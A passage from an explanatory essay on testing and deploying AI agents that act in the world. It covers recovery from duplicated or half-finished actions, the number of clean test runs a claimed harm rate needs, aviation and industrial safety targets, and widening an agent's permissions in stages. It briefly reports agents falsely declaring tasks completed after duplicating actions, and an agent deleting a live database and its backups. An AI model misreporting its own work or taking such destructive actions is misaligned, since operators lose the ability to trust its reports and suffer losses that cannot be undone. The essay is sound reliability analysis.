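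If nothing has changed yet, any recovery method works about equally well, but a half-finished change is much harder to recover from. Checking the current state first helped with only one of the four tasks, a software deployment in which the agent could see that the new version was already running and switch users over to it. In another, an interrupted command had left a lock on a code repository, and the method gave the agent no way to remove it. An agent needs a way to see a half-finished change, and permission and instructions to repair it.

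When the researchers made all 12 services able to recognize keys, recovery from lost replies rose to 97% with no duplicates, close to Li's result. Both studies used simulated services, so real ones may have delays and faults that neither study included.

### Compensating for an action that went through

When prevention fails, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a payment or canceling a booking. For a job with several steps, the harness can store a compensating action for each step as it finishes. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight.

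UndoBench provides little evidence on how well undoing an agent's mistakes works. Sah and colleagues left compensating actions out of the main comparison because the tasks didn't define any. They also left out checkpoints, partly because one company can't take a snapshot of another's payment system and restore it.

A compensating action rarely restores the original situation completely. A customer who gets a refund may already have paid an overdraft fee, and people who read a confidential email will still remember it after an apology. The refund can also fail, so it needs its own key and has to follow the same safe sequence. It must also target the right payment. If an agent sees two $500 charges and refunds both instead of just the duplicate, the customer ends up paying nothing.

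Someone also has to know that compensation is needed, and the agent's report is an unreliable way to find out. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. A company should compare the bank's records with its own list of intended payments every day, and refund any payment that doesn't match one on the list.

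## How much testing can show before deployment

Before a company lets an agent pay suppliers, it will want to know how often the agent does something harmful. It can run the agent repeatedly in a test environment and count the harmful runs, but ruling out a rare harm this way takes a very large number of runs.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose each run has the same probability p of causing harm, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance that n runs in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean runs that an agent with a rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

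(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 runs, or about 3,000. If each run lasts eight hours, the test takes 24,000 agent-hours. The last column of the table below shows how many harmful runs a provider would have each day if its agent failed at exactly the stated rate and customers started 50,000 runs a day.

| Claimed rate of harm | Clean runs needed | Test time with 100 agents running nonstop | Harmful runs a day |
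|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day | 500 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days | 50 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 days | 5 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.7 years | 0.5 |

If 1 in 10,000 runs is harmful, the provider has about five harmful runs every day. A customer that starts 20 runs a day has a 48% chance of seeing no harmful runs in a year, so many customers would reasonably conclude that the agent is safe.

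A good agent can also fail the test. An agent that causes harm in 1 run in 3,000 easily meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm. A test that allows one harmful run needs about 4,740 runs to give the same confidence, and this agent would pass it 53% of the time. Before testing starts, the tester has to fix the number of runs and how many can be harmful, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

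The length of the runs is a bigger obstacle than their number. Li's study of duplicate actions included nearly 2,900 short runs per model, so 3,000 short runs are clearly feasible, but no study described here comes close to that number with day-long runs. Even tests with short runs often use far fewer. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline cases five times each, and 130 runs without serious harm would support only the claim that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 44 runs.

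Five researchers at Princeton University expect autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and wrote in March 2026 that no current agent came close. Showing 99.999% reliability would take 300,000 runs without a failure. The range is the researchers' judgment, but other industries have set much stricter targets.

### Targets in aviation and process control

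In aviation, the acceptable failure rate depends on how severe the effect would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses the limits below for each type of failure. The last two columns apply the 3/p rule to hours.

| Effect | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 test units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
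| Major, such as much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries among passengers | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

An agent that causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 eight-hour runs does so about once every 8,000 hours. On the aviation scale, that rate would be acceptable only for failures with minor effects.

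Refineries and chemical plants use safety systems that act when something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts off the fuel when pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 grades these systems from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding level. A SIL 4 system that has to act at most once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those occasions. The full SIL 4 band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to a guide from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the lower end of that band.

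With a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 uses, a valve that acts once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years. An agent that made 1,000 payments a day at the same failure rate would get one wrong every ten days on average. The UK regulator HSE explains that engineers use an hourly failure rate for systems that act more than once a year, and at SIL 4 that rate must be below 1 in 100 million. An agent that works all day should have to meet an hourly limit too.

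### Why testing can't show such low rates

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing would take for flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

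Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate doesn't save enough time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Having several programs vote on each answer could make failures much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the programs share mistakes. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't rule out shared failures at very low rates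 either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a 100-year test would probably show no shared failures even though the system failed about 300 times as often as the independence assumption implied.

Adding a second model to check an agent's actions raises the same problem. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 run in 1,000, and the check misses 1% of harmful actions in a general test set. Multiplying these rates gives 1 undetected harmful action in 100,000 runs, which assumes the two models fail independently. If both models misread the same ambiguous requests, the check will miss many of the agent's actual mistakes, and the real rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

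Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but take little time to test. This could apply to agents if a tester saves the state of a run just before a deletion and tests only the next decision. Each test might then take a minute instead of eight hours, and 30,000 tests would take 500 agent-hours instead of 240,000. But these tests would cover only mistakes made at that step, and many failures start much earlier.

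### What other industries add to testing

Aviation engineers use design and analysis to show a one-in-a-billion rate of catastrophic failure, rather than counting crashes in test flights. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part can fail during any flight, however unlikely, and to design the plane so that no such failure is catastrophic. They add backup systems, keep those systems apart so that one failure doesn't cause another, and make failures visible to the crew. They also analyze how each part could fail and what would happen next, and check whether supposedly independent parts share a cause of failure, such as a design or maintenance error.

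Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact, and in simple ways. Even then, the FAA treats the calculated failure rate as a supplement to engineering judgment. A design that meets the one-in-a-billion figure on paper still doesn't comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Nobody can list all the ways a language model might fail, but a company can do this kind of analysis on the systems around the model. It would assume that the agent sends the most harmful request its permissions allow, then ask what else has to fail before the harm becomes permanent. At PocketOS, one wrong guess by the agent was enough to delete the live database and its ordinary backups, so the setup would have broken aviation's rule no matter how rarely the agent guessed wrong.

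A separate backup reduces the testing needed to show that permanent loss is rare. If the agent wrongly deletes the database in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to restore it fail, permanent loss happens in fewer than 1 in a million runs. The company can support this claim with about 3,000 clean agent runs and 3,000 successful restores instead of three million runs, although the combined claim has at least 90% confidence rather than 95%. A restore test is also usually much shorter than an eight-hour run. The restores have to follow deletions like the ones the agent might make, and the agent's login must not give it access to the backup.

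### Why agent tests carry over poorly

The 3/p rule assumes that test runs resemble live ones. Suppose an agent causes harm in 5% of the runs where it finds a forgotten password, and 1% of live runs contain one. The agent will then cause this harm in about 1 in 2,000 live runs. If the test environment has no forgotten passwords, even a million test runs won't reveal the problem. Tests of separate skills are also an imperfect substitute for tests of whole jobs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that strong performance on individual sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task.

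The rule also assumes independent runs. A tester might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 30 times each. At the extreme, if the task alone determines whether harm occurs, those runs amount to 100 observations and can only support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 34. The effective number of observations is somewhere between 100 and 3,000, but Lee's data suggest that tasks matter a lot, since more than three quarters of the combinations of model and task had the same result in all three runs. Repeating a task is a good way to measure consistency, but a tester who wants to show that harm is rare should use most of the runs on new tasks.

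Finally, the evidence applies to the version the company tested. If the harness changes every week, a ten-day test will never finish on the current version. A small change to a tool's description probably leaves most of the earlier evidence useful, but a new model could make much of it irrelevant. There is no simple formula for how much to discount it. The Princeton University researchers recommend repeating the tests regularly, because newer models aren't always more reliable.

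### Scores that blame the wrong part

The software that runs or scores a test can also make the result misleading, and the content-filter crashes described in the first section are a clear example. Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed the same odd ending in several runs, so they searched the text of all 184 failed runs in the Who&When collection. They found the crash in 26 of the 58 runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and in none of the 126 runs from the other system.

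In 25 of the 26 runs, the final answer came from the harness. The people who labeled the collection blamed the coordinating agent, whose request the filter had rejected, in four of these runs. In the other 21, they blamed another agent, usually the one browsing the web. A developer who relied on those labels would try to improve the browsing agent, and the filter would keep ending runs.

Some of the labels may still be right, because the browsing agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the final score doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without the crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend reporting agent errors separately from runs that the harness ended.

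Such crashes can also make an agent look safer than it is, because a run that ends early has less time to cause harm. If 45% of 3,000 harmless runs had crashed before the agent reached a risky step, only about 1,650 would count, enough to support a claim of 1 in 550 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose significantly and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. Some agents had looked overconfident because their correct answers had been marked wrong.

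### Getting more from a limited number of runs

Testers can learn more from each run by creating the rare conditions in which an agent is likely to fail. In Li's tests, the stronger models duplicated an action in 56% of runs where a request was still in progress when the agent gave up waiting. If such delays affect 1 live payment in 10,000, they would cause a duplicate in about 1 payment in 18,000. Ordinary testing would need around 54,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing a duplicate, while a tester who injects the delay into every run would need only four runs.

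The company has to know how often the fault occurs to turn the result into a live rate, and it can usually estimate this from its logs. It also has to inject the right faults. Rabanser and colleagues used faults that most models handled well, but these cover only some of the problems agents face in practice.

Repeated runs help find erratic behavior, but a handful of them can't show that an agent is reliable. If an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails at that task less than 45% of the time.

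Testers should also score harm separately from success, since an agent can finish the job and delete somebody's files while doing it. Rabanser and colleagues measure harm with two of their twelve reliability metrics. For the airline cases, an AI judge read the full record of each run and checked it against four rules, including that the agent verify the customer's identity and charge the right amount. A judge that saw only the final booking could have missed a skipped identity check.

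### Widening permissions in stages

In trial operation, the agent gets real requests, but software records its actions instead of carrying them out. Staff do the work as usual, and the company compares their actions with the agent's. If 200 payment requests arrive each day, the agent will have handled 3,000 after 15 days without moving any money. Because the requests are real, the company doesn't have to guess which situations to test.

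Testing an agent with its actions held back works well for single decisions but less well for long runs. If the agent emails a supplier and the software holds back the message, the supplier never answers, so the run can't continue as it would have in live use. A realistic copy of the company's systems solves only part of this problem, because someone still has to simulate the supplier.

After the trial, the company can widen the agent's permissions gradually. A plan for the payment agent might look like this, with one payment per run:

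| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on after | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Pay through a simulated bank with injected faults | 3,000 varied runs | The first wrong payment |
| Trial operation | Prepare payments that the software records but doesn't send | 3,000 requests | The first wrong payment |
| Small payments | Pay up to $100 at a time | 500 runs | The second wrong payment |
| Larger payments | Pay up to $5,000 at a time, with a daily cap | Regular review | The first wrong payment |

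The company can tolerate one mistake in the third stage because each one costs little. Over 500 runs, this rule has a 9% chance of unnecessarily stopping an agent that gets exactly 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, which the company considers acceptable, and a 96% chance of stopping one that gets 1 in 100 wrong. The company loses at most $200 before the agent is stopped, provided it notices each wrong payment before the agent makes the next one. After any stop, someone has to find and fix the cause, and the count starts again because the agent has changed.

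An agent may have a clean record at one stage only because its permissions prevented harm. For example, an agent that can't pay more than $100 may have wrongly tried to pay $5,000. The harness should therefore log every refused request, and the company should count those that would have caused harm as failures before it raises the limit.

The Princeton University researchers recommend setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox, with higher thresholds for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They don't suggest values, and the Dayos case study gives no error rates that could help set them.

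### Whether agents should wait for proof

Butler and Finelli's calculation means that testing can't, in effect, ever show that an agent meets the strictest failure-rate targets. Where those targets apply, requiring tests to show failure rates like those in aviation would therefore keep agents out of high-stakes work permanently. Aviation doesn't meet that standard either, since it relies on design and analysis to support claims that testing can't. The argument for the requirement still has some force, because the people who would suffer from a failure usually didn't choose to take the risk.

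Others would compare agents with the people who do the work now. Even the skilled people METR timed succeeded on only about half of its 1.5-hour tasks. If a company's clerks get 1 payment in 200 wrong and an agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, not using the agent leads to more wrong payments. This standard is also much easier to test, because it takes only about 600 runs without an error to show that the agent's error rate is below the clerks'.

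The comparison is fair only if the company gives the agent and the clerk the same jobs and scores them the same way, counting mistakes that a colleague would normally catch. It should also compare what the mistakes cost. Suppose the clerk makes a mistake in 1 job in 200, and each mistake costs $100. That averages 50 cents per job. The agent's ordinary mistakes average only 10 cents per job, but in 1 job in 100,000 it also destroys a $1 million database, which adds an average of $10 per job. The agent makes fewer mistakes, but they cost about 20 times as much per job overall. A test of 600 runs would almost certainly miss the database failure.

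Clerks' mistakes are also more varied. Fifty clerks will probably misread an unusual invoice in different ways, and some will ask a colleague, but fifty copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same night.

Human error is therefore a reasonable standard for frequent mistakes that the company can tolerate and correct. For rare disasters, testing alone can't show that an agent meets either standard, so the company needs limits that stop a single mistake from causing a disaster. If the payment agent can't access the database, the company doesn't need 300,000 test runs to estimate how often the agent would delete it.
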